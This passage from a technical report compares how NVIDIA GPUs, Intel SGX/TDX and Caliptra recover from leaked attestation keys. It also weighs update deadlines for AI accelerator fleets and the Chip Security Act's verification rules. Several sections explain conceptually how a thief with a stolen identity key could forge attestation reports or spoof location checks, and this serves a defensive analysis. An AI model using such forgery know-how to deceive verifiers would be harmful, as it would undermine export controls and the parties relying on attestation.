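The remedy for a leak depends on which key leaked. NVIDIA's documents do not give a recovery procedure for each case, so the effects in this table mostly follow from the design Gu and colleagues describe.

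| Leaked key | What the thief could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Keys for one connection between the virtual machine and the GPU | Read or alter the traffic that those keys protect | Start a new session, which creates new keys |
| Attestation key | Sign false reports for one GPU with particular firmware | Install firmware that changes the key, and reject the old firmware |
| Fused secret behind the attestation key | Compute that GPU's attestation keys for later firmware too | Revoke the GPU's identity certificate |
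| Device Identity Key | Certify his own attestation keys for any firmware | Revoke the GPU's identity certificate |
| NVIDIA's key for signing device certificates | Create identities for GPUs that do not exist | Revoke the provisioner's certificate, which also shuts out the genuine GPUs under it |

The connection keys are the easiest to replace. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret at the start of a session and derive all the connection keys from it. Gu and colleagues count 44 such keys on an H100, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and out. A new session doesn't protect traffic that someone has already recorded and can decrypt with the old keys.

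NVIDIA GPUs recover from a stolen attestation key much as Intel SGX processors do. Suppose a thief uses a flaw in firmware A to copy the key, and NVIDIA then issues firmware B. The GPU derives a new key from B's measurements, which the thief cannot compute without the secret fused into the chip. His certificate still contains A's firmware identifier. If he claims to run B, the verifier finds that the identifiers don't match, which NVIDIA's guide lists as an error. If he reports that he is running A, a hospital relying on the attestation can reject him once NVIDIA revokes A's manifest or the hospital sets its own minimum version.

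This works only if the fix changes the firmware that goes into the key. Gu and colleagues write that the GPU uses "specific firmware measurements" but do not list them. If the GPU used only the first piece of updatable firmware, a fix to firmware that loads later would leave the attestation key unchanged. The thief could then put the fixed version's measurements into a forged report, just as a thief with an Intel PCK can claim any version of the TDX module. NVIDIA documents the chain more clearly for BlueField-3, a network processor. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes one certificate that contains a hash of the hardware configuration and first updatable firmware, and another that contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. It would be useful to know whether the GPUs cover their later firmware in the same way.

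A stolen identity key is much worse, because the thief can generate an attestation key on an ordinary computer, write the newest firmware identifier into its certificate and sign the certificate with the stolen key. He can then copy the expected measurements from NVIDIA's manifests into his reports. Every check in the eight steps would succeed until NVIDIA revoked the GPU's identity certificate. Installing new firmware on the real GPU would not stop him, because he doesn't need any key that the firmware changes.

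A leak of the fused secret behind the attestation key would be nearly as damaging, and the public descriptions do not make clear whether that secret is separate from the identity key. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the chip package from their threat model because they are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is reasonable for a rented GPU, but as with AMD's glitched processors, an attacker who wants an identity to forge with can buy GPUs and afford to ruin several.

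### Intel and NVIDIA item by item

| | Intel SGX and TDX | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned keys | The PCK and sealing keys change when the CPUSVN rises | On Hopper, the attestation key changes with measured firmware and the identity key apparently stays the same. The derivation on Blackwell is undocumented |
| Certificate for a new key | Intel issues one for each chip and TCB level | The GPU signs its own |
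| Published status of old versions | TCB Info gives a status and a date for each level | NVIDIA can revoke a release's manifest or put it on hold. No "out of date" result is documented |
| Grace period | Twelve months by default, or none with early data | Undocumented |
| Revocation of single chips | Yes, through a list of revoked certificates | Yes, through OCSP |
| Rollback protection | Older microcode cannot compute newer keys, and attestation shows the older version | Attestation shows the older firmware. NVIDIA does not support some rollbacks, but whether the GPU blocks them is undocumented |

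NVIDIA can revoke individual GPUs and individual firmware releases. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the first full version of its OCSP service, released in July 2023, covered certificates for H100 devices and for driver and VBIOS manifests. If NVIDIA revokes a manifest, the owner can switch to a release that is still valid, but if it revokes the GPU's own certificate, the owner must replace the GPU.

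A revocation can also take effect quickly. The sample OCSP response in NVIDIA's documentation is valid for one day, so a verifier that always requests a current response could reject a withdrawn release within about a day, far sooner than under Intel's default policy. But unlike Intel, NVIDIA does not publish the date on which each old release will stop passing attestation, so owners would find it hard to plan for a sudden revocation, and relying parties cannot tell how long NVIDIA will tolerate a flawed release.

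NVIDIA's closest equivalent to Intel's "out of date" status is a certificate on hold, which normally means that the issuer has suspended it and can lift the suspension. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything an attestation result can contain, includes a warning for a certificate that NVIDIA has revoked with the reason "CERT_HOLD". A relying party can presumably treat this more leniently than a permanent revocation. The result also includes the driver and VBIOS versions, so a relying party can enforce its own minimum versions, but it has no SVN or date to show how far behind the GPU is.

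The rollback entry is uncertain because NVIDIA's wording is ambiguous. The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that a server using Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later does not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This could mean the GPU refuses the old firmware, or only that NVIDIA will not help anyone who installs it. In an article on Hopper, NVIDIA writes that its Turing and Ampere generations had already added "firmware revocation", so the GPUs probably have some way to refuse a release. A signature check alone would not block an old release, because its signature is still valid, as it was for Milan's old bootloader.

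Relying parties also depend on NVIDIA for the data behind all of these checks. Even when Intel's attestation service verifies a GPU locally, it gets the manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA. In 2025, NVIDIA announced that users would need an account key for these services from 15 August. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for sites without an internet connection that stores manifests and OCSP data on the customer's premises. Such a site learns of a revocation only when somebody refreshes the stored data, so the operator has to decide how old that data may be.

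### Caliptra

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that starts first and that later security checks depend on. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 for data-centre chips. Outsiders can inspect its circuitry and firmware, which would remove some of the guesswork that Gu and colleagues faced with the H100.

Caliptra's attestation keys depend mainly on firmware measurements. The chip starts from a secret in its fuses and mixes in a measurement of each firmware layer as it loads, so changed firmware gets a different key. Caliptra also uses SVNs, but mostly to prevent rollback. The chip can store a minimum SVN in its fuses and refuse firmware below it. This protects an honest owner's machine from old firmware but does not itself create new keys.

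The code for Caliptra's second major version also appears to include a one-way ladder of secrets tied to the SVN, much like the toy chain of five keys. A chip that used the ladder could have version-bound keys for stored data and measurement-bound keys for attestation. However, a chip maker might not use it, so its presence in the code does not show that any accelerator on sale has version-bound keys.

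It is also unclear which accelerators contain Caliptra. NVIDIA helped start the project, but the H100 does not seem to rely on it. Gu and colleagues trace the H100's start-up to NVIDIA's own Foundation Security Processor and, on some boards, a separate Microchip controller. For a newer accelerator, a buyer would need the maker to confirm which version of Caliptra the chip contains and whether Caliptra's keys sign the attestation reports. A maker could use Caliptra to check firmware at start-up and still sign reports with its own fixed identity key.

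## Applying Intel's model to AI accelerators in the field

An accelerator maker cannot add fuses, ROM code or a key derivation to a chip it has already sold, so it must prepare for a leak before selling the chip. It must also run a service for as long as people rely on the chip's reports. Intel does both for SGX and TDX, but the parties relying on its chips' reports are mostly customers deciding whether to send their data to a machine. With AI accelerators, the relying party may be a government agency that wants to know where the chips are or what they are running, and the chips may belong to the company the agency is checking.

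### What the maker has to build before the sale

| Requirement | Purpose | Experience with earlier chips |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that change with the SVN of every firmware layer | A thief with an old key cannot sign for patched firmware | AMD's Naples chips kept one key for life, so a stolen key passed for any version |
| A root secret that only fixed start-up code can read | The new keys stay secret | Researchers took the root seed from Milan chips and could compute every later key |
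| Certificates for versions that do not exist yet | Relying parties can recognise the new keys | Intel keeps secrets from which it can compute each new certificate |
| Signed updates that do not depend on another company | Owners can meet a deadline | The median computer maker took 52 days to release an SGX fix in a BIOS |
| Rollback protection | Nobody can bring back a flaw that the maker has fixed | Milan chips still accept the flawed bootloader that AMD replaced in 2021 |
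| Enough version numbers for the chip's service life | The maker does not run out of new keys | One generation of Intel chips needed SGX fixes in seven quarters between 2018 and 2023 |

Thieves may target the stored secrets behind Intel's certificates, but a chip maker may not need to store such secrets. *T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a design for reconfigurable chips in which each device generates its own private key before it goes to its owner. The key never leaves the device, and a provisioning service publishes the matching public key beside the device's serial number. Each device has only one key, so it could not recover from a leak. A chip with a 32-step version chain could instead compute all 32 public keys at the factory. For 100,000 chips, the maker would sign 3.2 million certificates and would not need to keep any private keys.

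This would not work for AMD's scheme, in which three layers with 256 versions each allow about 16.8 million combinations per chip. The maker would have to use one version number for all the firmware, so a security fix to any part of it would use up a step in the chain.

To protect against rollback, the maker can either let old firmware run and rely on the keys to reveal it, as Intel does, or set a minimum version in the fuses, as Caliptra allows. The fuse setting is stronger but permanent, so if new firmware crashed a large training job, the owner could not go back to the old version. The maker could reduce this risk by waiting a few weeks after each release to raise the minimum, so that owners could try the new firmware first.

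### What somebody has to run afterwards

After the sale, the maker has to keep looking for flaws, issue fixes and publish a signed list that gives each version a status and a date. Relying parties should get this list from the maker, because an owner could supply an old one. Each fix also needs a deadline, and the owner has to face some consequence for missing it.

The hospital in the earlier examples could withhold its image keys from an outdated server. An agency has no such keys to withhold from a company that trains its own models on its own chips, and an accelerator that fails attestation can still train at full speed. The agency has to withhold something else the owner wants, such as a licence for the next shipment, or impose a legal penalty.

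On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, which rent out computing on Nvidia chips, will have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

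The company has not said when the obligation begins or which generations of chips it covers. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has not disclosed penalties or an enforcement procedure either. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a claim that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. If so, a provider that refused would lose a commercial advantage, but its chips would keep working.

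A chip maker is not the ideal party to set update deadlines, because the owners who would miss them are its customers. Intel extended its grace period to twelve months partly to avoid shutting customers out. An agency could use the maker's list of versions but set its own dates.

### When the owner is the party being checked

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes using attestation to let developers prove that secret software has passed an audit without showing anyone the code. Because TEE.fail made attestations cheap to forge, Imamura advises against running the audit on a machine that someone with a reason to cheat can physically access. He recommends that a neutral third party host it and considers cloud companies natural candidates.

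An agency can follow this advice when it is checking a customer who rents accelerators from a cloud company, but not when it is checking a company that trains models in its own data centre. That company can practise an attack on a few of its chips for months and then use it on the rest.

An SGX operator who postpones a security update usually does so to avoid trouble. A company whose AI accelerators are under inspection might delay one because the unfixed flaw lets it send false reports. If the grace period for updating is published, the company also knows how long those reports will be accepted. The inspecting agency could reduce this benefit by accepting reports from old firmware only provisionally during the grace period and inspecting some of the sites that sent them.

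Some owners keep clusters off the internet to protect their models from theft. These clusters cannot download updates or answer an agency's challenge directly, but staff can carry both in on a storage device and carry the signed replies out. The agency would have to decide how long a cluster can go without replying before it counts as failing, because otherwise disconnecting a cluster would be the easiest way to avoid the deadline.

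Owners with connected clusters may object that an update interrupts training. It does, but the loss is usually small because training programs save their progress at intervals and can continue from the last saved point. Stopping the whole cluster for four hours during a 90-day run loses about 0.2 per cent of the run's time. The larger risk is that new firmware behaves differently and causes faults. An owner might reasonably ask for a few weeks to test it on a small cluster, but has a much weaker case for waiting until the whole run is over.

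### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 accelerators and discloses a flaw on day 0. The owners of 98,000 update them at a steady rate over the next 90 days, and the owners of the other 2,000 never do. The maker has to choose the day when reports from the old firmware stop passing.

If the deadline is d days (d ≤ 90), 98,000 × (1 − d/90) honest chips fail when it arrives. Their owners lose, in total, 98,000 × (90 − d)²/180 chip-days of accepted reports before updating, where one chip-day is one chip for one day. The holdouts get 2,000 × d chip-days of accepted reports before they are caught.

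| Deadline | Honest chips that fail on that day | Chip-days that honest owners lose | Chip-days accepted from holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 65,300 | 1,960,000 | 60,000 |
| 60 days | About 32,700 | 490,000 | 120,000 |
| 90 days | None | None | 180,000 |
| 12 months | None | None | 730,000 |

Extending the deadline from 90 days to twelve months would help only the holdouts, who would gain 550,000 chip-days. Shortening it to 30 days would take 120,000 chip-days from the holdouts, but honest owners would lose about sixteen times as many. The shorter deadline would also make holdouts harder to find, because they are only about 3 per cent of the chips failing on day 30, compared with all of those failing on day 90.

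The best deadline depends on how harmful a false report is. If accepting a chip-day from a holdout did as much harm as an honest owner losing one, a deadline of about 88 days would minimize total harm. The best deadline would be about 72 days if accepting it did ten times as much harm, and about 35 days if it did thirty times as much.

Real fleets do not update evenly, and many owners would probably wait until just before the maker's deadline. The maker would therefore need to measure how fast its customers can update. The example also counts each holdout as one chip, although a thief could use one extracted key for many fake machines.

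An agency could set separate dates for checking versions and imposing penalties. From day 0, it could compare reports with the newest version list, as relying parties can with Intel's early data, and it could impose penalties only from day 90. Owners who delayed would avoid penalties for 90 days, but the agency would know from the start which chips had not been updated and could ask their owners when they would update them.

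### Reports signed before a break was found

The update deals with future reports, but an agency may already have years of old ones on file. In Imamura's scheme, an old certificate fails verification if the maker has since revoked the version it was signed under. The developer must then rerun the work on a repaired machine to get a new certificate. If the rebuilt software is identical to the original, the developer does not have to redeploy it.

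The rule suits work that somebody can repeat at reasonable cost, but much of what an agency would want to know about AI accelerators depends on work that doesn't meet that condition.

| What the old report says | What the agency can do after the break |
|---|---|
| The owner built a program from particular source code | Have the owner build it again on updated chips |
| A model got a particular score in a safety test | Have the owner run the test again, if he kept the model |
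| A training run used particular data and produced a particular model | Have the owner repeat parts of the run, and compare the reports with other records |
| A chip was in Malaysia in April | Look for shipping papers, inspection records or power bills, because nobody can repeat April |

The date the agency received a report also matters. Someone who steals an old key today can sign a report and date it last year, so the agency should reject any report that it first receives after the disclosure. A report logged before then cannot be a recent forgery, but it could still be false if the owner had found the flaw earlier and kept quiet about it. SGX chips were on sale for almost three years before Foreshadow became public, so a log made before disclosure is useful evidence that a report is genuine, but not proof.

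Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, but an agency could repeat randomly chosen parts of it. Suppose the owner saved the model's state every day of a 90-day run and gave a false account of 10 of those days. If the agency had 10 random days repeated on updated chips, it would have about a 71 per cent chance of including at least one false day, at a ninth of the original cost. The results would have to match the saved states closely enough for the agency to tell a false account from the small numerical differences that large training runs can produce. Even a perfect match would show only that the run could have happened as described. The owner might also have used other chips for work he did not report.

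An agency that expects to need old reports should therefore decide in advance what else to collect. It could ask owners to keep saved states and training data for a fixed period. It could also log every report when it arrives and store the version data used to check it. A later reviewer could then see that a report was valid when the agency checked it, even if the same check now returns "out of date".

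### Replacing a lost root secret

If the root secret itself leaks, new firmware does not restore trust. A maker could prepare for a leak by putting spare secrets in the fuses or storing the secret in memory that the chip can rewrite, or it could replace the chip afterward. Public descriptions of the Intel, AMD and NVIDIA processors discussed above do not include a recovery procedure that uses spare or rewritable root secrets, so the comparison here is based on how earlier secrets leaked.

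The maker could put spare root secrets in each chip and certify all their public keys at the factory. The start-up code would read only the secret in use and lock the others. After a leak, a signed update would set another fuse to permanently retire the exposed secret and move the chip to the next one. The extra fuses would take up little space, but each chip would have a limited number of spares.

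A rewritable secret has no such limit, because the chip can generate a new one whenever necessary. The difficulty is proving that the new public key belongs to the genuine chip. Normally the chip would sign its new key with the old one, but a thief with the old root secret could sign his own key the same way. In *T-Edge*, provisioning happens before the owner has the device. Repeating it later would require an inspector to visit the chip or the owner to send it back. An advanced processor might also need a separate memory chip to store the secret, and an attacker could tap the connection between the two chips.

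| How the secret leaked | Spare secret | Rewritable secret | New chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from the maker's records | Works if the records did not include the spare | Works if someone confirms the new key at the chip | Works if the maker has secured its records |
| Flaw in updatable firmware | Works if the spare was locked and the update fixes the flaw | Works after the update, with the same confirmation | Works with fixed firmware |
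| Flaw in ROM code or the fuse lock | Probably fails, because the flaw exposes the spare too | Probably fails for the same reason | Works only if the maker has corrected the design |
| Extraction by the chip's owner | Fails while he has the chip | Fails while he has the chip | Works only if the new chip resists his method |

Spare secrets are therefore most useful against a theft from the maker. They would have done little for Milan, where the researchers bypassed the protection on the fuses. They also don't help much against a determined owner, who can extract the second secret with the equipment he used for the first.

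Replacement covers more cases but can cost far more. At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, a maker could easily replace a single chip whose key had leaked, but replacing the whole fleet in the example after a flaw exposed it would cost $3 billion. The agency would also have to make sure somebody collected the old chips. A revoked accelerator still computes, so an owner who kept it after getting a new one would have an extra chip that no longer counted in any report.

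It would be cheaper to put the identity key in a small separate security chip on the accelerator's board and replace only that chip. But the owner could then move the chip to another board, so its signature would no longer prove which accelerator it came from. The maker would have to bind the chip to the accelerator with another secret, which could also leak.

### What the Chip Security Act says about updates and leaks

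The *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025) is the main American bill on verification features for exported AI chips. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The department would also have studied ways to verify what a chip is running and to change how illegally acquired chips work.

In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a revised version as part of the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the department a year and a choice of mechanisms, including inspections, location checks over the network, and periodic "attestations" from American companies that they still control their chips. These attestations are company statements, which no chip has to sign. The revised text no longer lists workload verification or changing how a chip works among the methods to study.

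The bill was close to passing at the start of December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Her sources said it had changed very little, but Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

Huizenga's version deals with compromise mainly through reporting. The department may require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited country. Companies would first have "reasonable time", as determined by the department, to check or repair the mechanism. The department may also require them to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof a mechanism. But the text sets no deadline for security updates and has no procedure for replacing a leaked key.

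Companies could still face serious consequences for a violation, because it would break American export control law. Intel's model has no such outside penalty when the owner has no customer to satisfy. The Commerce Department could also record each chip's location and user, and demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips.

The bill would leave the versioned keys to the makers. Huizenga's text explicitly does not direct the department to mandate location verification that requires physical changes to hardware. That spares makers an expensive redesign, but a maker cannot add a missing key derivation later. A review due two years after the bill becomes law could lead to stronger requirements, which the department would have up to two more years to impose. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, requirements based on the first review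 might not arrive until the end of 2030.

Huizenga's text also excludes ordinary central processors. The exclusion hardly affects a location check that uses only the GPU's signature. It would matter if the department later wanted reports on what the GPU was running, because those also depend on attestation from the central processor beside it, and TEE.fail's researchers learned to forge that attestation.

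### Location checks with a stolen key

Some location checks would depend on the keys discussed here. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, since light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply from a chip 2,500 kilometres away would take at least about 25 milliseconds. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with NVIDIA's H100.

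A smuggler who copied the chip's identity key could leave an ordinary computer with that key near the server and ship the chip elsewhere. The computer's replies would arrive on time with valid signatures. If the identity key were fixed, BIS could only have the maker revoke the chip after someone discovered the theft. With versioned keys, BIS could require the key from the maker's next update. The computer would be unable to produce that key if the update fixed the leak and the root secret was still safe.

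The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location checks based on delay are complex and often unreliable for finding a precise location, and that other kinds are easy to spoof. The imprecision is less of a problem than it sounds, because export controls often depend on the country rather than the building. However, a slow reply could come from a nearby chip on a poor connection, so BIS could not treat it as proof of smuggling.

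The Center's other objection is harder to answer. Even if BIS knows that a chip is in Singapore, it may not know whether the chip serves a large American cloud company or a Chinese shell company. Re-keying doesn't solve that problem, so BIS would also need records of the chip's owners and users.

Following up failed checks would also take staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the House committee's version of the bill would require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. In the fleet example, a 30-day deadline would give those ten people about 67,300 failing chips to investigate, nearly all of them held by honest owners. A 90-day deadline would give them 2,000.

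### Backdoors and disabled chips

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's main criticism is that the required mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities in American chips. Any feature that accepts outside commands gives attackers another target. Foreign buyers may also suspect that the chipmaker or the American government could use the feature to spy on them or disable their chips, and those who do might choose a competitor's products.

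Supporters answer that the bill does not require such control. FDD Action (2026), a group that urged House members to vote for the bill, said that one of its rules ensures that the mechanisms do not affect how the chips work. Huizenga's wording is narrower. Under it, nothing in the text directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a feature that stops chips outside a permitted area, anything else that may hinder a chip's functions, or mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. This wording does not clearly ban the department from requiring such features, and the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

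Huizenga's text explicitly calls for an analysis of new vulnerabilities only in the later review of stronger mechanisms. The department has to consult cybersecurity experts before it chooses the initial mechanisms, but it would be safer to require the analysis before companies install anything.

Intel's model partly addresses both worries, because an outdated SGX processor keeps working and loses only its clean attestation result. An agency could run the same system for accelerators without having the power to disable any of them.

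A suspicious buyer would still have to worry about the updates, because the maker signs them and could in principle send one customer firmware that spies on him or stops the chip. Publishing the firmware's source code and a list of every signed release would make this harder to hide. Customers could then check that they had received the same firmware as everyone else and refuse any release not on the list.

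Some governments may consider a penalty after the fact too weak, especially for smuggled chips whose new owners they cannot penalize. A chip that stopped working without a current approval would enforce the deadline automatically, but clerical errors would then cause outages. In round 19, Intel's data wrongly listed patched servers as failing. Those servers kept running, but an automatic cut-off could have halted them all.
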